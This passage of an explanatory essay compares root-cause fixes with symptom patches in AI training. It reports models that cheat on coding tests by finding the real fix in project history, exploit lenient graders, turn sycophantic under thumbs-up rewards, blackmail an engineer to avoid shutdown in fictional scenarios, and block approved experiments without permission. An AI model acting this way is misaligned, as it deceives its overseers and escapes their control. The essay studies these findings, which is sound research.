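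The copy trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the copy trained with the old tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. During training, however, the copy with the new tests had appeared to do worse. By step 250 it had solved 29.0% of its tasks in all eight attempts, against 40.9% for the other copy, presumably because the old tests accepted so many wrong fixes. Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once, so luck may account for some of the gap, although the copy with the new tests scored higher at every step they compared.

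Tests can also be too demanding. On 1,233 other tasks, the tests required something that was missing from the bug report, so Liu and colleagues rewrote the reports. A model trained on a collection that included the tasks with rewritten reports and excluded those with faulty tests did better than one trained on the same number of rejected tasks.

A more rigorous experiment on smaller models found almost no gain in ability from training with more tests per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixed the main analysis in advance and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks, five times with the original tests (about three per task) and five times with a different, larger set (about 105 per task). Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but on new tasks the models trained with the larger set were only 0.20 points better (90% interval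 −0.42 to 0.74).

Differences between the two experiments may explain their results. Training raised Zhang's models by less than three points on new tasks in either condition, so weak tests could hardly have reduced the gain by much. Only 77 of the 250 tasks had a detectable loophole, whereas Liu and colleagues chose only tasks that had one. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were also mostly ordinary errors rather than exploits. The model had made such errors before training, and they didn't become more common. Better tests probably help most when a model is learning a lot and can find loopholes for itself.

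The replacement tests also had faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the new ones, and could confirm errors in only 47.6% of them. Some of the rest were correct programs that a faulty new test had rejected.

### How bad a faulty grader can be

Zhang studied errors already in a set of tests. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a perfect grader while training two small models to add and subtract decimals, so they could compare the faulty versions with the original and track the models' real accuracy throughout.

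| Error in the grader | What happened to real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Rose more slowly, but reached about the same level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

The two keywords had different effects because they led the model to answer in different ways. A model that opened with "Certainly!" still worked through the sum, but a model using the word "python" wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output. In one case it gave −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Since such answers earned full reward, the model gradually lost the ability to do arithmetic.

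The share of wrong answers that a grader accepted at the start was a poor guide to whether it would cause a collapse. Some graders that rarely made mistakes at first still caused one, because the model learned to produce the wrong answers they accepted. Random mistakes are much less harmful, since a model can't learn to trigger them.

These errors are artificial, and a developer would notice a grader that rewards the word "python". But the experiment is the clearest evidence that one repair can remove a form of cheating and prevent a large loss of ability. It also suggests that developers should prefer a slightly too strict grader to a slightly too lenient one.

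### Repairs that need repairing

Developers increasingly use language models to write tests, which is hard to do well. Rajan ran such tests against the reference solutions and found that 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct fix. An AI judge then reported that the new tests had repaired seven of the exploitable tasks, but they had repaired only one. Checking each test by running it worked far better. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set, this produced a test that rejected the wrong fix and accepted the correct solution.

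A developer can also replace the tests with a model that grades the answers. This avoids some mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer because of its format, but the grader can itself be exploited. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on graders, reports that answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could fool many of them. Such tricks raised the average rate of wrongly accepted answers to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B.

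This kind of repair has made models worse. Egashira and colleagues cite 2025 experiments on mathematics problems in which model-based graders judged a set of existing answers more accurately than fixed rules did. But the models trained with these graders ended up less capable, because they learned to exploit the graders. A developer who compared only the graders' accuracy would therefore have chosen the wrong grader.

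The environment can leak answers even if the tests are sound. When Liu and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on bug fixing with the usual set-up, it cheated in 19 of 60 trials, mostly by finding the real fix in the project's stored history. They removed the history and blocked internet access, and found no cheating in another 60 trials. The share of bugs the model appeared to fix fell from 65% to 50%. The first score had been too high, so the drop doesn't mean the model became less capable.

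Closing known leaks doesn't remove a model's tendency to look for others. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that cleaning up environments reduced the advantage of several known shortcuts, but that models still tried to use them. Developers therefore combine several measures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers deleted the project history, ran the tests in a separate environment that the model couldn't tamper with, and had another model inspect every passing solution. Solutions judged to be cheating received no reward. As with any model-based grader, training may favour cheats that the inspecting model overlooks.

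### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Tests cannot establish whether a conversation helped someone, so developers partly rely on users' opinions. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025 included a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model can earn their approval without helping them.

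OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29, a few days after the release, and explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second account on May 2, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including the new reward, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

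A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 0.2 and raises its thumbs-up reward by 0.5. If the thumbs-up reward has a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, flattery changes the total by

0.5w − 0.2(1 − w)

Training discourages flattery at a weight of 10%, where the change is −0.13, and encourages it at 40%, where the change is +0.08. The switch happens at about 29%, so a developer could raise the weight several times without seeing a problem, and then one more small increase could start training the model to flatter.

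Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and most early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to back them up and released the model. The early users' approval was particularly weak evidence, because the new reward had trained the model to win approval.

OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt was a symptom patch. The rollback removed the cause by restoring a model trained without the update, but it also removed whatever the update had improved, including any better use of memory. Repairing the reward could have avoided that loss of capability.

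For later models, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, adjust its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let volunteers try some updates before release. It also added sycophancy to the tests a model must pass. These repairs are sensible, but neither account includes measurements of sycophancy or ability in a model retrained with the corrected rewards. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered. The case is good evidence that a faulty mix of rewards can make a model worse, but much weaker evidence about the benefits of repairing it.

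Finding the reward that caused a behaviour can take a long time. OpenAI needed two investigations to trace its models' mentions of goblins to the reward for the Nerdy personality, even though such mentions are much easier to count than instances of flattery.

### Tests that reward guessing

The tests that companies use to compare finished models can create a similar problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because common tests reward it.

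Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can learn spelling in pretraining because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave a little.

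They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring a correct answer at 1, declining at 0 and a wrong answer at −t/(1 − t). This is the earlier calculation of when declining beats answering, worked backwards, with the penalty set so that answering beats declining only when confidence is above t. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. With no penalty, answering has an expected score of 0.6. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point and the expected score is 0.2. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points and the expected score is −0.6, so the model should decline.

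The scoring rule can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. The older model is more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one scores −4. The newer model scores higher with any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer.

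GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from caution, not from knowing less. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and measured accuracy of 16.0% for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini. When told always to guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%. An ordinary accuracy test would have recorded the newer model's caution as a loss of capability.

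They also tested a simple way to reduce made-up answers, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this lowered the accuracy of all four leading models they tried; GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. When errors carried a one-point penalty, stated in the prompt, the same method raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A company that looks only at accuracy would therefore reject this method, even though it makes the company's model more reliable.

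This supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that changing the tests would produce better models. A public test affects training only indirectly, through the methods and models that companies choose. Other causes of hallucination may matter as much. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists people's preference for agreeable answers as one, and also describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. OpenAI disputes claims that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. Declining avoids false statements, but the model still can't answer those questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that real users seldom say how confident they want a model to be.

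Later tests suggest that announcing the rule isn't enough for small models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the threshold. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they would still have scored better by never answering.

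A developer can build a rule, such as declining to answer when unsure, directly into the training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The loss depends on the size of the reward.

If the reward for declining to answer is too large, the model may stop answering. Moon cites experiments in which this kind of training produced a model that declined every question. A model that is right on 35% of questions, and can't yet tell which ones, averages 0.35 points by always answering. If declining earns 0.5, it scores higher by never answering, and once it stops answering it gets no more practice. Such a model never makes anything up, but it is useless, so a developer who repairs a reward that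 encouraged guessing has to check how many questions the model still answers correctly.

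## When the data behind a harm also carries useful ability

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can take away something users want, whereas closing a loophole in a programming test does not. A poisoner and a pharmacology student may need the same facts about snake venom, and if the developer removes the text that teaches those facts from the training data, neither can get them from the model.

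When the data behind a harm also carries useful ability, removing it is probably the best counterexample to the claim that root-cause fixes preserve capability. How much this problem matters depends on how precisely a developer can separate the dangerous text from the text around it.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the data and the others on filtered data. To filter it, they first searched for documents containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every match, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Milder versions used a classifier to check the matches and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute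 used.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects closely related to biological weapons. They dropped 405 questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Filter | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, harder version | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
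|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier review in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list, with classifier review throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because they had learned tricks for choosing between options. General ability hardly changed. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from one reading test, so they're weak evidence that filtering improved the models.

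O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the filtered knowledge by training the models on 24,453 papers about the forbidden subjects for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models protected by circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it reads harmful text. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

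Before any tampering, though, circuit breaking suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering did, with similarly small effects on general ability. Circuit breaking is a symptom patch because it leaves the knowledge in the weights. In this comparison, filtering, the root-cause fix, lasted longer but didn't preserve more capability.

The resistance has limits. The researchers note that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands, but they expect good training data to be harder to get, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also questions whether the missing information is the only reason these models were slow to relearn.

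### What the general scores can hide

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a loss of 24 points in four of them would lower the average by only 1.7 points, which is the drop in the table's second row. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately, as benign knowledge that the model should keep. They left virology and medical genetics out of that test because both overlap heavily with the dangerous questions. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss in those two subjects. Clinical knowledge and professional medicine counted only as part of a combined score for 53 subjects.

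The word list gives some idea of what the models were not trained on. A random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics". An article on how an inactivated vaccine produces memory B cells would have matched the list. When the researchers set their classifier to delete only the matches it rated more likely dangerous than not, it removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents the word list deleted were harmless.

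*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering out data on one subject can substantially damage a model's ability in another.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A more precise filter can keep more of the data on neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, so a web page about growing lettuce could lose its sentence on salmonella and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

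Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Many of the other documents also contained a few medical tokens, which the filter missed. The token filter instead changes what the model learns from each document. With the filter, the sum that pretraining maximises becomes

Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In a version called masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. In the stricter version, called removal, it sees a placeholder instead.

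With token removal, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both filters reduced scores on two sets of medical exam questions to roughly the level of guessing.

Token filtering slightly lowered accuracy in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. Rathi and Radford also meant to preserve knowledge of public health, psychiatry, and pregnancy and childcare, which they didn't define as medicine, but they don't report separate scores for these. Stricter filter settings made the models worse at everything.

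The filtered models lost almost all of their medical ability, so our patient could no longer get a useful answer about captopril and ibuprofen. They also gave no indication that they lacked the knowledge. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the masked model gave "bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as causes. Removing knowledge to prevent misuse can therefore cause a malfunction, because the model makes up an answer to a question that a filter would have refused or passed to another model.

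Refusal training can reduce this problem. Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline medical questions and answer others. After token removal, the model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. They suggest that the model only had to tell words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. After document filtering, the model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

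### When removing bad data backfired

Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator released in November 2022, and users soon complained that it was worse at drawing people than the previous version. The company acknowledged that the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and it used a less aggressive filter for version 2.1 about two weeks later. It had also replaced the part of the system that interprets prompts in version 2.0, so the filter may not explain every complaint.

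A more careful filter could have kept those ordinary pictures. In other cases the bad data is itself useful. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at recognising it. A company that wanted to use the model to moderate a forum would need it to recognise toxic text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether training on toxic data could make toxicity easier to suppress later. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, a web collection filtered with a list of rude words, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and they trained two models at each level. They then tried to make each model less toxic with a prompt, with preference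 training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), or by steering 30 attention heads as the model wrote.

The table compares models trained without 4chan posts to models whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
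|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the treatments applied to both, it was less toxic. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model led to a similar loss of ability, though the clean model's loss was slightly higher. At those settings, the clean model scored 19.8 for toxicity and the 4chan model scored 8.2. The advantage shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

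Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so steering can subtract it with less effect on everything else. Probes of the models' activations support this only modestly, because training on 4chan data raised the probes' average accuracy by about one percentage point.

The experiment is imperfect evidence about filtering because the researchers added 4chan posts to the clean text instead of replacing part of it, so the models that saw 4chan also had more training data. But the extra text alone is unlikely to explain why steering worked so much better.

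This seems to contradict the results for biology, where removing the data worked well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differ because the biology harm depends on knowledge, while toxicity is a tendency. A model can learn a fact about altering a virus only from the few documents that contain it or something close to it, but it can produce abuse without precise knowledge because insults use ordinary words. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds a similar pattern across recent studies, in which filtering out whole fields of science or engineering gave more durable protection than filtering out toxicity or narrow scientific topics.

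### Giving the knowledge back to people who need it

A filter around a model can apply different rules to different users. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. The knowledge is already in the weights, so Anthropic only has to change what the filter blocks. It can also withdraw this access later.

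As a hypothetical example, suppose 1% of benign tasks need dual-use biology. The full model scores 0.80 on them, a weaker fallback model 0.60, and a model that never learned the subject 0.30. Removing the knowledge lowers the average score over all benign tasks by 0.005. A filter that sends all those tasks to the fallback model lowers it by 0.002, or by 0.001 if half the tasks come from verified users who keep access to the full model. The filter loses this advantage if it also blocks a lot of ordinary biology, as Fable 5's did at launch.

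A developer can't switch on knowledge that a model never learned, but can supply it in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer. An attacker could exploit this by supplying the passage. A company that controls access to its model could also use it, by connecting the model to a database that only trusted users can reach. Supplying facts this way probably can't replace years of training in a subject.

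Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. In their experiments, filtering was most effective early in training, and starting it 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. They infer that a developer could add the missing material later with a reasonable amount of compute, rather than training the full model from scratch, while an attacker would still need a large amount to do the same.

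Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put both versions into one model. They added a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. During training, a virology paper always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only half the time. Switching off the module after training removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

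An 800-million-parameter model built this way kept the wanted subjects and excluded the others about as well as separate models trained on filtered data. Training separate models for the five combinations the researchers tested took five times as much computing. Four modules allow 2⁴, or 16, combinations, so one model could serve a virologist, a security team and the public.

The modules also worked better than ordinary filtering when labels were imperfect. When half the training data had no subject labels, filtering let unlabelled virology papers through. The filtered models predicted text in the subjects that filtering was meant to remove as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. Models with modules switched off performed like an ordinary model after 60% of its training, so they still had considerable ability in those subjects.

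Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and didn't give them the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They also accept that there may be no method that can separate abilities that overlap heavily. For example, a virology module doesn't solve the problem of live vaccines if the vaccine maker and the attacker need the same part of virology.

### Models that anyone can download

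Trusted access depends on the developer running the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't enforce a classifier, however accurate, or recall the copies. Before release, the developer therefore has to choose between removing the knowledge, using fine-tuning that an attacker can undo fairly easily, accepting the risk, and not publishing the weights.

Removal looks much better compared with those alternatives. If a developer would otherwise withhold a model, releasing it without virology gives most users everything they wanted. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could also delete the dual-use modules before release and keep the complete model for customers they trust.

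A user who downloads Li and colleagues' 4chan-trained model can run it without the steering that reduces its toxicity, and it is then more toxic than a model trained on clean text. Mixing in toxic data makes the most sense if the developer controls how people run the model or suppresses the toxicity through training, though users can weaken that training too.

Filtering an open model's training data doesn't stop a user from attaching a search tool and letting the model read what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may then add little, since the user could have done the same search. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using such passages, but none of the defences they tried withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

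Developers have published little about how they filter for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes removing sexual content and personal data, and defers filters for individual harms to future models. Almost all the evidence on how removal affects neighbouring subjects therefore comes from small research models.

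## Whether a fix removed the behaviour or hid it

A fix that barely changes a model will probably preserve its capability, but it may also leave most of the undesired behaviour in place. Suppose a pharmacy tests its chatbot on 50 questions about captopril and ibuprofen, gets 20 wrong answers, and trains the model on reworded versions of the same questions. The chatbot now answers all 50 correctly and does everything else as well as before, but it still gives the old wrong answer when a patient asks about ibuprofen by a brand name.

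Comparing two fixes at equal suppression doesn't help if the test misses the behaviour that one of them left behind.

### Training on near-copies of a test

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments that placed AI models in fictional dilemmas as agents with access to email and other tools. Some models did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

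*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, describes the company's attempts to stop this. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first had Claude write scenarios that closely resembled the test, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well and trained the model on them, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

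The researchers then had the model answer with extra instructions, such as to be open about its reasoning and leave final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The actions in these examples were no better, but the answers discussed the ethics of the choice, and training on them worked much better.

The most efficient dataset was quite unlike the test. Its transcripts show a user who faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. In one, a security specialist at an electricity grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to act with less human approval.

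| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, showing the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data also did better than either set of near-copies with reasoning on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Its success depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so the subject of the conversations doesn't explain the success.

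Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action. A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, partly supports this. They trained a model to put its answers to mathematics problems in a box, and it then boxed only 10% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began by saying that the model always boxes its answers, the figure rose to 94.5%. However, an irrelevant sentence in the same place raised it to 62.5%, so some of the benefit of stating a reason may come from something else. They can't explain why the irrelevant sentence had this effect.

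Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Near-copy training fails the breadth test, and it also makes the original test less useful, because a good score is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak, but they expect it to "narrowly fix the symptom" when the fault is broader.

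Even the better methods don't guarantee good behaviour in new situations. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a new scenario in which an AI research agent objects to an experiment its team has approved. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20. This fault is much milder than blackmail, and both models told the team what they had done. The rates are also rough, because the researchers were deliberately looking for failures and the samples are small. A result of 8 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%.

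### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the training for other skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so it didn't cover how to act as an agent inside a company. They think this gap was largely responsible for the model's behaviour in the test. On this account, the model treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does.

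Several results fit this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises also helped, even though the tools were useless for the task.

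The evidence against the other two explanations is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but in their main experiment they used only exercises meant to make the model harmless. The improvement counts against faulty safety rewards, but it can't rule out a contribution from training in coding or other skills.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also gives a reason for caution about the stories. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, a second on documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. The first two differed on questions close to those documents, but not consistently on more realistic tests. Both did better than the third on a blackmail test, so even the stories about bad AIs seemed to help. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the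 subject more prominent to the model, and that such training could make models better at recognising tests. The experiment included no safety training, so its results don't refute Anthropic's account of a gap.

### The missing capability scores

Neither of Anthropic's accounts reports how the new training affected coding, reasoning or general knowledge. The advice data may have had little effect on them, since it was only 3 million tokens and Claude had written the answers itself. But without test scores this is a guess, so we can't conclude from this work that a root-cause fix preserved capability.

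De la Fuente and Conmy measured capability after a related kind of training. Other researchers had trained Qwen3-32B on Claude Opus answers that applied a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to harm people for its own ends. De la Fuente and Conmy repeated this training and also tried adding Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests. They measured misbehaviour as the average of the rates at which the model let a person die and stole data in simulated agent tasks.

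| Training | GPQA Diamond (science) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | About 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's answers, with Qwen's own mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, Qwen's own afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Claude's answers alone nearly eliminated the harmful actions but lowered the science score by 22 points. Part of the loss came from questions the model never gave a final answer to, but it also did worse on the ones it finished. Mixing in Qwen's own answers avoided nearly all of the loss, which fits the earlier finding that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing.

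The last row shows why a developer has to measure behaviour and capability on the same model. Adding the ordinary answers afterwards restored the science score, but the harmful actions also returned. A developer who had tested behaviour before this step and capability after it would have reported good results on both, although no single model achieved both. The last row comes from a separate series of runs, so its exact figures are less comparable than the others.

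### Faults that appear only under certain prompts

A fix can also pass a broad test but leave a fault that particular prompts bring out. Training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general, and *Conditional misalignment* tested several ways of preventing this, including mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations.

When 20% of its training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers to the same questions were misaligned, as were 31.2% of GPT-4.1's.

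How much this matters depends on what people use the model for. If a share q of requests resembles the faulty training data, the overall rate of misaligned answers is

R = q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀

where m₁ is the rate on those requests and m₀ the rate on all others. A standard test measures only m₀. Taking m₁ as 22.3% and m₀ as zero, R is about 0.2% for a general chatbot where 1% of requests resemble the data, and about 11% for a coding tool where half do. Real programming requests may well set off the fault less often than the researchers' template, so these figures are only illustrative.

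In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs, matched the original model's. In earlier work, models that were openly malicious after training on insecure code had done worse on this test.

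Mixing in good recipes was a symptom patch, because the poisoned recipes were still in the data and the model still learned from them. But a developer who relied on these tests would conclude that the mixture had removed the fault without reducing capability. The result shows that a model can have a hidden fault without scoring lower on TruthfulQA. It doesn't show that the model's capabilities were undamaged, because TruthfulQA covers only a small part of them.

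Training on good data afterwards worked better. The researchers took GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and gave them 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, which is about ten times the rate without the prompt, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. A fault this rare is easy to miss. If each answer independently had a 0.41% chance of being misaligned, even a tester who knew the right prompt and collected 100 answers would have about a 66% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

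### Inoculated models

Inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted behaviour during training, had mixed results. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with a prompt calling them malicious behaved well without a system prompt, but misbehaved under some harmless ones, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". They misbehaved especially often under a prompt that closely matched two of the instructions xAI had removed from Grok, about not being afraid to offend people and reflecting the tone of a post. The original GPT-4.1 did not misbehave under that prompt. This makes it more plausible that such instructions cause misbehaviour mainly in models already disposed to it, though it doesn't show that Grok was one.

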